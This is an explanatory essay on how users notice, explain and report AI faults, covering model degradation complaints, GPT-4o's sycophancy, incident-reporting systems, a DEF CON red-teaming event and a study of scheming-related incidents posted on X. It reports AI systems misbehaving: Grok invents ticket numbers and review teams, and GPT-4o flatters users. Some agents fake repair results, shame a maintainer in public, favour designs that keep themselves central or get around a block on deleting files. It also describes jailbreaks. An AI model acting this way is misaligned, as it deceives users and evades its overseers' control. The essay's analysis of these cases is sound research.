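Users had accused Anthropic of saving money in the same way the previous summer. Willison (2025) observed in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. This time, however, Anthropic admitted that a botched upgrade had made Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours. It then found other faults. According to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), one had affected some requests to another model, Sonnet 4, from 5 August to 4 September.

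There were three overlapping faults. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had sent some requests to the wrong servers, some replies contained strange characters or broken code, and the system had too often chosen lower-quality output. Anthropic denied reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The 2025 faults were all accidents in the systems that run the models, whereas in 2026 the company had decided to make the agent reason less. The theory of deliberate cost-cutting was therefore further from the truth in 2025, although users described the symptoms correctly both times.

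The misdirected requests also help explain why users disagreed so strongly about whether anything was wrong. At the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 were misdirected, according to InfoQ (2025). If each request had independently had a 16% chance of being misdirected, 97% of people who sent 20 requests would have had at least one go to the wrong server. But Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, points out that the routing was "sticky", so a session that went to the wrong server tended to stay there. If each person's requests had always gone to the same server, 16% of people would have had all 20 misdirected and the other 84% none. The real pattern was somewhere in between. A user whose session had gone well could sincerely tell a frustrated user that Claude was fine.

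A person who thought that Anthropic weakened Claude at busy times would have compared mornings with evenings, and might have given up after finding no difference. Starting a new session, or asking a colleague to try the same prompt, would have been a better test.

*The Claude Code Nerf* recounts that Anthropic's internal checks missed these faults partly because Claude is good at recovering from its own mistakes. An agent that makes three errors and corrects them still passes a test that covers only the final result, but its user sees the errors and has to wait while it fixes them.

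### Had GPT-4 slowed down for the winter?

In late 2023 ChatGPT users complained that it had become lazy, giving short answers or refusing to finish tasks. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the change "certainly isn't intentional", according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* Some users suggested that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December. This theory is compatible with how language models work, because the current date can be part of the context.

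It was also easy to test. Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task many times, telling it half the time that the month was May and half the time that it was December. Willison (2023) reproduces his results. The 477 May replies averaged 4,298 in length and the 477 December replies averaged 4,086, about 5% less. Lynch calculated that a difference this large would almost never arise by chance.

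Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that Lynch had used a t-test, a standard way to compare two averages, on lengths that did not follow the bell curve the test assumes. Using a test he considered suitable, Arawjo found no significant difference, according to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*. A t-test is usually reliable on such data when the groups are as large as Lynch's, so the objection alone does not invalidate the result. But a result that disappears under another reasonable test is weak evidence, and other people had trouble reproducing it, according to CIO Dive.

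Even if Lynch was right, the effect was too small to explain the complaints. His figures imply that a random December reply would be shorter than a random May reply only about 60% of the time. No one could notice that difference in ordinary use, and replies that were 5% shorter would not account for complaints that the model refused to do the work.

Users could still have been right that ChatGPT had changed. CIO Dive compares the episode with a Stanford and Berkeley study, published that July, which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had become significantly worse at some tasks over time. The winter theory was also a harmless mistake, since someone who believed it could act on it by spending a few seconds telling the chatbot that it was May. Anyone who doubted the theory could run Lynch's experiment, but outsiders had no comparable way to test whether a company was secretly saving computing power.

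### The update that flattered its users

Users have to be annoyed enough to write a complaint, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating takes a single click, so companies can collect many more ratings than complaints. They can also use the ratings to train the model, which contributed to a fault in April 2025.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several reward signals score the model's replies during reinforcement learning, and for this update the company had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had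 been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose an honest reply to a weak business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.78 to 0.63. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.70, and it wins whenever the thumbs signal counts for more than 40%. This can happen even if every rating is honest, because people who like being praised are correctly reporting that they like it. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used. It also suspects that ChatGPT's memory made the flattery worse in some cases.

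OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it. They seemed to like it, and the company's automatic tests also looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

After the release, users complained that the model had become obsequious, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports. OpenAI was watching user feedback and its own usage data, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

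The ratings and the complaints came from the same public but were based on different evidence. A rating usually concerns one reply and comes from the person that reply has just praised. A complaint can draw on a week of use, or on screenshots of the chatbot praising other people's bad ideas just as warmly. Users who enjoy the praise at first may find it tiresome or worrying by the twentieth reply. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

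People could recognise this fault without a correct understanding of reinforcement learning, because the flattery was visible in the replies. It affected ordinary conversations, and OpenAI had given the model to all its users at once. This probably helps explain why the company acted within days. The faults in Claude Code affected different groups at different times, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other.

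### Complaints when nothing has changed

A rise in complaints does not prove that a product has become worse. The expected number of public complaints is roughly

complaints = N × f × d × r

where N is the number of sessions, f the share with a fault, d the chance that the user notices the fault, and r the chance that a user who notices it posts a complaint. Suppose that there are a million sessions, 2% have a fault, users notice half of the faults, and 1% of those who notice one complain. This produces 100 complaints. If the number of sessions doubles and a popular post makes people three times as likely to complain, there will be 600, although the product is exactly as reliable as before. The public sees the complaints but usually not N, the denominator needed to turn them into a rate.

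OpenAI faced this problem in autumn 2025, when more and more users said that Codex, its coding agent, was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team spent a week testing possible explanations. The team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also had more users, who used it more often, connected it to more outside tools, and had more sessions that grew so long that the harness had to replace the conversation with a summary, which reduces accuracy. Users whose results got worse because of these summaries were right about the results, even though the model was the same.

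In another case, users complained in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become worse. Alex Albert of Anthropic replied that an investigation had found no widespread problem and that the company had changed neither the model nor the system that runs it. The Decoder, which reported the exchange, describes such complaints as a recurring pattern. But this evidence depends on the company's own checks, which missed real faults a year later.

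*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) avoids that weakness by using models known to have stayed the same. It analyses 1,260,967 votes that people cast between May 2023 and August 2024 after comparing replies from two such models. The study followed the same people over time, and they learned the models' names only after voting, so rumours about a particular company could not sway them. It attributes the apparent decline to rising standards. People who choose to compare chatbots may differ from those who post complaints, and the votes all predate the Claude Code affair, which had real causes. Still, the study gives good reason to expect some complaints about any popular chatbot, even one that never changes.

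Readers can rarely tell from a complaint's wording whether the model has become worse or the user's expectations have risen. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, one user wrote that no trace remained of the extraordinarily impressive model of the first days. A later reply announced that OpenAI had released a fix, although the complaint itself sounds like it came from someone whose expectations had risen.

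Users can test whether a chatbot has got worse or their own standards have risen if they save some prompts and replies from when it was working well. When it seems to get worse, they can run the prompts again several times and ask someone else to judge the old and new replies without knowing which are which. If standards have risen, the old replies will now disappoint too. But the prompts have to be run under the conditions in which the trouble appears. Short questions in new chats, for example, would not have revealed that Claude Code lost its reasoning after an hour's break.

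## From a bad experience to a usable incident report

Hundreds of vague complaints can show a company that its chatbot has got worse, but a report of a single fault has to be useful by itself. Somebody must notice the fault, blame the system for it, decide it is worth reporting, find a place to report it, and describe it. The people who receive the report then decide whether to act on it (triage). If half the cases dropped out at each of these six stages, one fault in 64 would lead to an accepted report.

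A mistaken belief can stop a real fault at any stage, and it can also turn a harmless event into a false alarm.

| Stage | Belief that could cause a miss | Belief that could cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | It looks up its answers, so I needn't check them | It remembers everything, so it must be broken if it forgets something |
| Blame the system | Bad answers come from bad questions | A person is secretly writing the replies |
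| Judge it reportable | The second answer was fine, so the fault has gone | It has to obey, so any refusal is a fault |
| Find a channel | Telling the chatbot is telling the company | It lied to me, so this is a matter for the authorities |
| Describe | Only my last question affected the reply | It told me why it did it, so that is the cause |
| Pass triage | One clear failure proves my case | Five failures in 100 tries can't be luck |

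The evidence for these links comes from separate studies of separate stages, and none of them counted how many reports a belief prevents.

### Noticing a fault and blaming the system

People seldom think of chatbot faults until something reminds them. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 non-experts, starting with general questions about language models and moving on to mock conversations in which one misbehaved. Six people mentioned something bad when asked what language models are and how they work, and 14 did when asked what they thought of them in general. Participants brought up faults even more readily once they had a specific conversation in front of them.

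One participant had asked a chatbot how to jump-start a car. The answer did not give the right direction for connecting the cables or mention switching on one of the cars, but it "sounded really confident". This participant knew enough to notice the gaps, but a driver who has never jump-started a car is more likely to need the instructions and to miss the gaps in them.

A driver who does spot the gaps may think the question was too short. Some of Banks's participants faulted the human user when an AI behaved badly, and the savvier ones blamed poor prompting. The wording of a question does affect the reply, but most people would ask this question in a few words, and an answer that leaves out a necessary step is faulty even if a longer question would have produced a better one. In this case, knowing more about chatbots makes a person less likely to report the fault.

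The chatbot may encourage users to blame themselves. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) identified five concerns about ChatGPT in Reddit discussions. One was that it blames users for its own limitations.

Other people report a real fault but blame the wrong party. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examines user reviews of Replika, a companion chatbot, and finds that some reviewers claimed real people were posing as the chatbot and manipulating them. The chatbot had sent users messages saying it was human and could see them through their cameras. These claims were probably hallucinations, so a report of a spying employee would have been a false alarm. But the reviewers were right that the product had sent them disturbing messages, and a company that rejected their reports because no employee was watching would have missed that fault.

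### Deciding what is worth reporting

Many people do not know which faults a company wants to hear about. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a joint project with eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features. When a feedback form listed problems to choose from, the list always covered answer quality, such as accuracy or tone, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. Users who can't find their problem on the list may conclude that the company isn't interested in it.

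Language models sample their replies at random, which makes this decision harder. Someone who expects a computer to behave the same way every time may ask again, get a good answer, and decide that the fault has gone. The opposite mistake is to think the variation is deliberate. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) reports interviews with 20 users of AI companions. One said that a chatbot might refuse a request four times and comply when the user pressed "retry" again, and doubted that the developers could be unaware of this.

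The company may have known that users could get past a refusal by retrying, but the pattern does not prove it. If a chatbot refuses a request 80% of the time, and each try is independent, it has a 67% chance of complying at least once in five tries, whatever anyone at the company intended. The pattern is still worth reporting, because a refusal gives little protection if the user can get past it by trying again a few times.

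### Finding somewhere to report it

Of the 40 products that Frik and colleagues inspected, eight had no feedback tool. Some others had one on their website but not in their mobile app. The tools usually began with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down.

Frik and colleagues then asked 13 eBay users to try a prototype while imagining that an AI feature had gone wrong. The users thought the thumbs were suitable for reporting an unhelpful answer. When the problem seemed more serious or more technical, some didn't use the thumbs, especially those who saw them as a simple vote. They looked instead for a "report" option in the menus, or expected to tell the chatbot itself, which they thought would allow a fuller discussion.

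Reporting a problem to the chatbot works only if the company has built a way for it to pass reports on, and the chatbot's claim that it can do so is poor evidence. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a user who suggested corrections to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, through the chatbot Grok. Over several months Grok invented ticket numbers, review queues and human teams that were supposedly handling the suggestions, but nobody had received them.

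Specialists have trouble finding the right channel too. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI companies, security organisations and public databases. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about the available options. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. A person who found a flaw affecting several companies' models often had to fill in a different form for each company.

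FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, lets a person write one report and send it to several companies, agencies and databases. The person first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. A full report has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the form stops there and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime.

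Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about the form's design, including 14 academics and nine people from AI developers, but no group of ordinary users. Some academics could not tell whether the form was for everyday users or specialists. The designers decided to serve both, using plain labels, defining technical terms and accepting "unknown" as an answer. But the people who tested early versions by filing reports were security researchers and red-teamers reporting flaws they had already identified. They had passed the first three stages before the test began, so it remains uncertain how an ordinary user, such as the driver with the jumper cables, would manage.

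### Reporting under the law

Recent laws on AI incidents mostly require companies to report to governments. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
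- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A developer has 15 days to report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law also requires the office to set up a way for the public to report these incidents. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act sets a deadline of two days for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for any other "serious incident".

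Hardly any fault a chatbot user notices would meet the Californian definition. The fourth category could also mislead people who think a chatbot lied to them, because it covers a model that deceives its developer about its controls, not one that gives a user a false answer. For most faults, a public channel with a broader definition is more useful. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, two independent collections of AI incidents, accept reports from anyone. In the United States, people can also complain to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, without showing that the problem counts as an AI incident.

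Automatic monitoring cannot replace such reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some of those people may have been engineers or business customers, so the figure does not measure how much ordinary users contribute.

### Describing what happened

Suppose the driver reports the jumper-cable answer. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model and version a person used, and whether they used it through the company's own website, a programming interface or another firm's product. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a single thing will leave out these details and write only its name.

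Suppose also that the driver had told the chatbot a month earlier to keep its answers short, and the product had saved this as a note. The note could explain why the reply skipped steps. A driver who believes that only the question affects the answer won't mention it, and engineers who try the same question on a new account may get a complete answer and close the report. Longpre and colleagues compared forms by the kinds of information they collect, which included steps for reproducing a fault but no separate item for stored memory.

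Reporters may answer with a folk theory when a form asks them for the cause of an incident. An early version of FLARE-AI had a section on "responsible factors", such as the training data or the system's hidden instructions. Longpre and colleagues consulted academics, who objected that reporters often cannot know which factors were responsible, especially when the company keeps its system secret.

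Trained researchers disagree about causes too. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 incidents from three public databases, all involving children. Two people independently coded a sample of 150, and their agreement was 0.73 out of a possible 1 for the kind of harm and 0.67 for what had gone wrong. By the usual standard, both figures support only tentative conclusions.

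One of these incidents shows why it is hard to name a single cause. A weapons-detection system at an American high school mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers classified this as a reliability failure of the system, but they blamed the severity of the incident on the school's procedure, which did not require a person to confirm the alarm before armed police responded. A form with separate fields for "what happened" and "what I think caused it" would preserve the account of the event even if the explanation was wrong.

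A user's belief about a chatbot is sometimes part of the incident. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm. Its form for people reporting on someone else's behalf included a question about whether the affected person had said that the AI was conscious, alive or a real person, and space to describe changes in the person's behaviour or emotions. A developer's logs might show that a chatbot agreed with a user, but a relative may be the only one who knows that the user then stopped seeing friends.

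### When the company blames the user

Even a well-described report can be doubted or go unanswered. A few of the companion users whom Eom and colleagues interviewed had tried to report harm. One had a companion that began to make unwanted sexual remarks and would not stop. The user said that when people raised such problems in the company's forum, the lead developer would reply, "you must have said it somewhere". A Replika moderator suggested to another user that they had probably tried to jailbreak the chatbot (trick it into breaking its rules). A third had filed a formal disability complaint against OpenAI and had heard nothing after more than a month. These are the users' accounts, which Eom and colleagues did not set out to check with the companies.

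The developer's reply did not address the complaint. It plausibly explained the mechanism, since earlier text in the context does affect later replies, but a companion that takes up a passing remark and cannot drop the subject when asked has a fault even if the user made the remark. Reviewers who know how chatbots work can therefore reject a report of a real fault for the same reason that savvy users fail to report one.

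### Two hundred flaw reports in two days

The public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 tested reporting as much as it tested the model. According to *To Err is AI*, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, over two days and filed 200 reports. The organisers paid $7,400 of the $10,000 they had set aside for rewards.

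A panel judged whether each reported flaw was important, supported by the evidence, and in contradiction with the model's documentation. The organisers had deliberately filled that documentation with claims no model could meet. They counted any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope as a flaw.

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review because the flaw seemed insignificant. It most often rejected reports because they gave an example of a known failure without showing a systematic problem.

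This surprised many of the hackers, because conventional software works differently. A password page that lets in one intruder will usually let in the next person who uses the same trick, so one successful attack proves there is a hole. A language model may fail once and then handle the same request correctly 99 times, so the hackers had to learn that an attack that worked once might not work again.

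One security engineer began by submitting jailbreaks, single prompts that got past the model's safeguards, and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 reward for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. People could mass-produce jailbreaks, and they submitted so many that by evening the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. The engineer was frustrated again, but after several discussions with the panel he produced more systematic evidence. He won $2,350 in total: two $500 rewards, a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, and another $350, which equals seven small rewards. *To Err is AI* argues that he would have given up without the small rewards.

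A policy researcher instead read the documentation closely and found that it could be taken to mean OLMo was suitable for legal advice. The researcher showed that the model readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the panel changed the documentation to rule out that use. Finding this flaw took little hacking skill, and a lawyer or a tenant with a housing dispute might have found it too.

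The participants could not see how the system's parts worked together. A separate filter, WildGuard, was supposed to catch harmful requests. While reading the reports, the panel discovered that the event's version passed these requests back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo might not follow, instead of blocking them outright. A participant who blamed the language model for a harmful answer would have been wrong about the cause, but the report would still have been good.

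The reporting software kept every prompt and reply, so nobody could submit the failures and hide the successes. Even so, spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data. Volunteers and panel members also ran an informal help desk, and several participants who had started with single examples were writing good reports by the end. Someone who fills in a web form at home doesn't have a log or help desk like these.

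### One failure in a hundred tries

Suppose a model's documentation lists a 1% rate of harmful answers to a certain kind of request, and a tester makes 100 such requests. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A tester who reports one harmful answer has therefore shown only what was already documented.

Five or more failures in 100 tries would be very unlikely at a 1% failure rate. The chances of exactly zero, one, two, three and four failures are about 36.6%, 37.0%, 18.5%, 6.1% and 1.5%. These add up to 99.7%, which leaves about 0.3% for five or more.

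| True failure rate | At least one failure in 100 tries | Five or more failures in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 99% | 56% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 98% |

A tester who gets five failures in 100 tries therefore has good evidence that the true failure rate is higher than the documented rate, if they planned the 100 tries in advance and counted them all. Someone who keeps trying until the fifth failure and reports only the failures has much weaker evidence.

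One person's report of repeated failures is weaker evidence when many people use the model. If 200 people each made 100 requests of a model with a true failure rate of 1%, about 127 of them would see at least one failure, and there would be a 50% chance that somebody saw five or more. A panel that heard only from that person would wrongly conclude that the documented failure rate was false. It could discover the mistake by asking for another 100 tries.

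This standard suits claims about how often a model fails, but it shouldn't apply to every report. If a chatbot gives a child instructions for self-harm, the company should want to know after the first time. A fault that affects 1% of replies can reach many people, whether or not the company has documented it. An incident report needs only one event, because it records that something happened, not how often.

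Ordinary users can rarely try a prompt 100 times, and some faults are too dangerous to repeat. The company can run the repeated tests for them if they supply the exact text and the circumstances. FLARE-AI's optional field for a session identifier would help the driver with the jumper cables more than learning statistics would, because it lets a developer look up the original conversation.

### Looking for incidents on X

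Researchers can also bypass reporting forms and collect what people have already posted. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, did this for scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of a system's users or developers. They searched the social network X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

| Step | Posts or incidents left |
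|---|---|
| Search for posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or an alarmed reaction, and include an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| A cheap language model picks out posts that might be relevant | 183,420 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 scores the evidence from 0 to 9, and posts with 5 or more remain | 895 |
| The researchers merge posts about the same event and exclude experiments | 698 |

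The 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a broader category than scheming. A case could qualify if the system acted against its user's wishes or concealed something, even if it did not do both. About three quarters of the incidents (516) scored 5, which could mean partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9.

In the highest-scoring case, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer who maintains the library rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post that shamed him by name. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not include anything like this. The agent's behavior was alarming but public, so it is a better example of misalignment than of concealment.

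Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the 183,420 posts transcripts, but these are posts that the first model thought might be relevant, after the researchers told it to include doubtful cases. They are not a sample of conversations with AI. Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.4%, which shows how selective the later steps were. Calculating how often AI systems scheme would require dividing by the number of sessions in which they could have done so, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot supply this number.

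### How talk of intent shapes the sample

Suppose an agent tells two programmers that it has saved their files when it hasn't. One posts a screenshot captioned "it lied to me", and the other posts the same screenshot captioned "save bug, lost an hour". The first post is likely to match a search for words about scheming. The second will enter the collection only if it contains another search term, such as an expression of shock. People who think chatbots have intentions are therefore more likely to appear in the data than people who think they are faulty tools, even if both saw the same behaviour.

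To avoid counting a dramatic description as evidence, Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the scoring model to judge the behaviour, not the user's reaction, and to give no points to a post without a transcript. They also told it to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, and to exclude or heavily penalise hallucinations, jailbreaks, jokes and long role-plays about sentience. These rules can remove false alarms from the collection, but the second programmer's post is still missing because the search never found it.

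Users can also produce some of the evidence by questioning the model. In one incident, an agent recommended a design that kept it in a central role, and "admitted" to a "control bias" when its user confronted it. In another, an agent faked results to make a repair appear to work, and said it did so to stop the user being angry. The stated motives are much weaker evidence than the faked results, which are evidence of what the second agent did. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six models, likewise treats such self-explanations as plausible text. Shaffer Shane and colleagues urge similar caution about incidents that rest mainly on a model's written reasoning.

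The scoring could produce many false alarms. To check it, two experts rated 52 posts, and their agreement was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their joint ratings, the best result of nine models. But the researchers had chosen the 52 posts to include every behaviour they were looking for, whereas real cases are rare among the 183,420 posts. A test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate as low as one in 400, but if the model wrongly gave a 5 that often, it would add about 460 false reports, about half of the 895.

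Merging duplicates was difficult too. The researchers recognised that 112 posts described the same deletion of a user's email by an OpenClaw agent. However, they counted five posts about Replit as five incidents, although two of them apparently described the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database, which happened before the study period. A few such errors would hardly change the total, but they show how an old event can be counted as a new incident.

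### What the 4.9-fold increase means

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the number that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. The share of screened posts that became incidents therefore rose about 2.9-fold.

This comparison best answers the objection that people had simply started talking more about scheming. If that were the whole explanation, incidents and screened posts should have risen at about the same rate. They didn't, so the posts themselves, or the way the model scored them, must also have changed.

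AI systems may have become more inclined to act against their users' wishes, but people were also using agents more. OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during the study period. If people ran five times as many agent sessions and the agents misbehaved at the same rate, incidents would rise about fivefold. Agents also leave logs of their actions, and a screenshot of a log is stronger evidence than a story about a strange conversation. People may also have learned which screenshots convince others. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use and changes in reporting could explain the rise.

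Critics had objected that laboratory research on scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked clear hypotheses, and used artificial situations that encouraged bad behaviour. Collecting real cases answers the objection about artificial situations well, because an agent that gets around a block on deleting files during ordinary work is not responding to a contrived scenario. The objection about anecdotes still applies, because even 698 of them cannot show how common the behaviour is or distinguish a hidden goal from a misunderstood instruction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that scheming is hard to establish conclusively in any single case, and that poor understanding of instructions may better explain some of the most damaging cases.

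The collection is more useful for showing that certain behaviours happen outside laboratories, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues propose using it as a source of ideas for experiments. It also contains cases that were mostly missing from incident databases, which rely heavily on news stories, and these seldom cover incidents such as a deleted folder. But many X users are technology professionals, so the collection is probably more informative about coding agents than about the chatbots that most people use for health questions or homework.

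Researchers could measure how much the talk of intent matters by running a second search for plain words such as "bug", "error" and "lost my work", and scoring the screenshots without the users' comments. If both searches found the same behaviours, increasing at the same rate, the users' theories would have made little difference to the trend.

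## Predicting errors and calibrating trust

Most people don't have time to check every answer a chatbot gives, so they have to guess which ones are likely to be wrong. Several experiments have measured how well people guess and what they base their guesses on.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it matches the rate of correct answers. If someone is 80% sure of each of 50 answers, about 40 should be right. Discrimination means having more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, and a person can have either calibration or discrimination without the other.

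Suppose three people judge the same ten answers from a chatbot, of which seven are right and three are wrong.

| Person | Confidence in each right answer | Confidence in each wrong answer | Calibration error | Discrimination (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.5 |
| Tom | 99% | 90% | 27.7 points | 1 |
| Ruth | 95% | 10% | 6.5 points | 1 |

To get the calibration error, we group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Tom is 1 point off on seven answers and 90 points off on three, so his error is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 90 = 27.7 points. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

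Nadia is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers to check. Tom ranks the answers perfectly, but if he checks only those he is less than 80% sure of, he will check none. Ruth would check the three that need checking. People therefore need discrimination as well as calibration to rely on a chatbot more where it is right.

### What models know and what users think they know

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these carry some information about whether its answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of that information reaches users. They showed 301 people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. Each person saw 40 questions, either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and estimated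 the chance that the model's answer was right.

The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. They also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right, so someone used to a chatbot doing better could reasonably have expected more. The choice of questions less easily explains why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

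Other participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Their AUC averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model only stated whether it was sure of its answer. A detailed explanation from a person usually shows some knowledge of the subject, but a language model can write one for a wrong answer.

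People did pay attention to phrases such as "I am not sure". In a simulation based on ratings they had already collected, the researchers kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's actual confidence, and both calibration and discrimination improved. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not help participants choose better answers on the multiple-choice questions, probably because they knew too little about the subjects. A warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up. When participants overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

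Even a model that reported its confidence perfectly would not expose every error. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews tests on realistic factual questions and finds that models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time can reduce its error rate to 5% only by withholding more than half of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would withhold at least 375 right ones along with about 230 wrong ones.

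Asking a chatbot how sure it is will not solve the problem either. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) studied 11 models and found that their reported confidence was, on average, higher than their accuracy.

### Expecting a chatbot to find hard what people find hard

People tend to judge a chatbot's answers as they would judge a person's when they have little else to go on. A strong maths student might fail an easy problem 2% of the time and a weak student 30% of the time, so the weak student is 15 times as likely to fail. Their failure rates on a hard problem might be 50% and 90%, which makes the weak student only 1.8 times as likely to fail. A teacher who starts with even odds should be 94% sure that a student is weak after a failure on the easy problem, but only 64% sure after a failure on the hard one.

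The same reasoning misleads people about a chatbot if it does not tend to fail at the tasks people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this reasoning "human projection". They gave 414 problems from an international school mathematics test to ChatGPT 3.5 and to human participants. ChatGPT got 82% right and the humans 67%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to fail the problems people found hard than the ones they found easy.

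Another 1,133 participants predicted how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do on a problem. They could revise their prediction after seeing ChatGPT or that person succeed or fail on a different problem. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard, but this expectation was only about half as strong as it was for a person. They also lowered their predictions more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem and raised them more after it solved a hard one, though neither reaction was justified for this model on these problems.

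Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar pattern with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. Half of the parents saw mistakes a person might make, and the other half saw equally useless answers that no reasonable person would give. For example, if someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless but understandable, while advice on the best baby food is bizarre.

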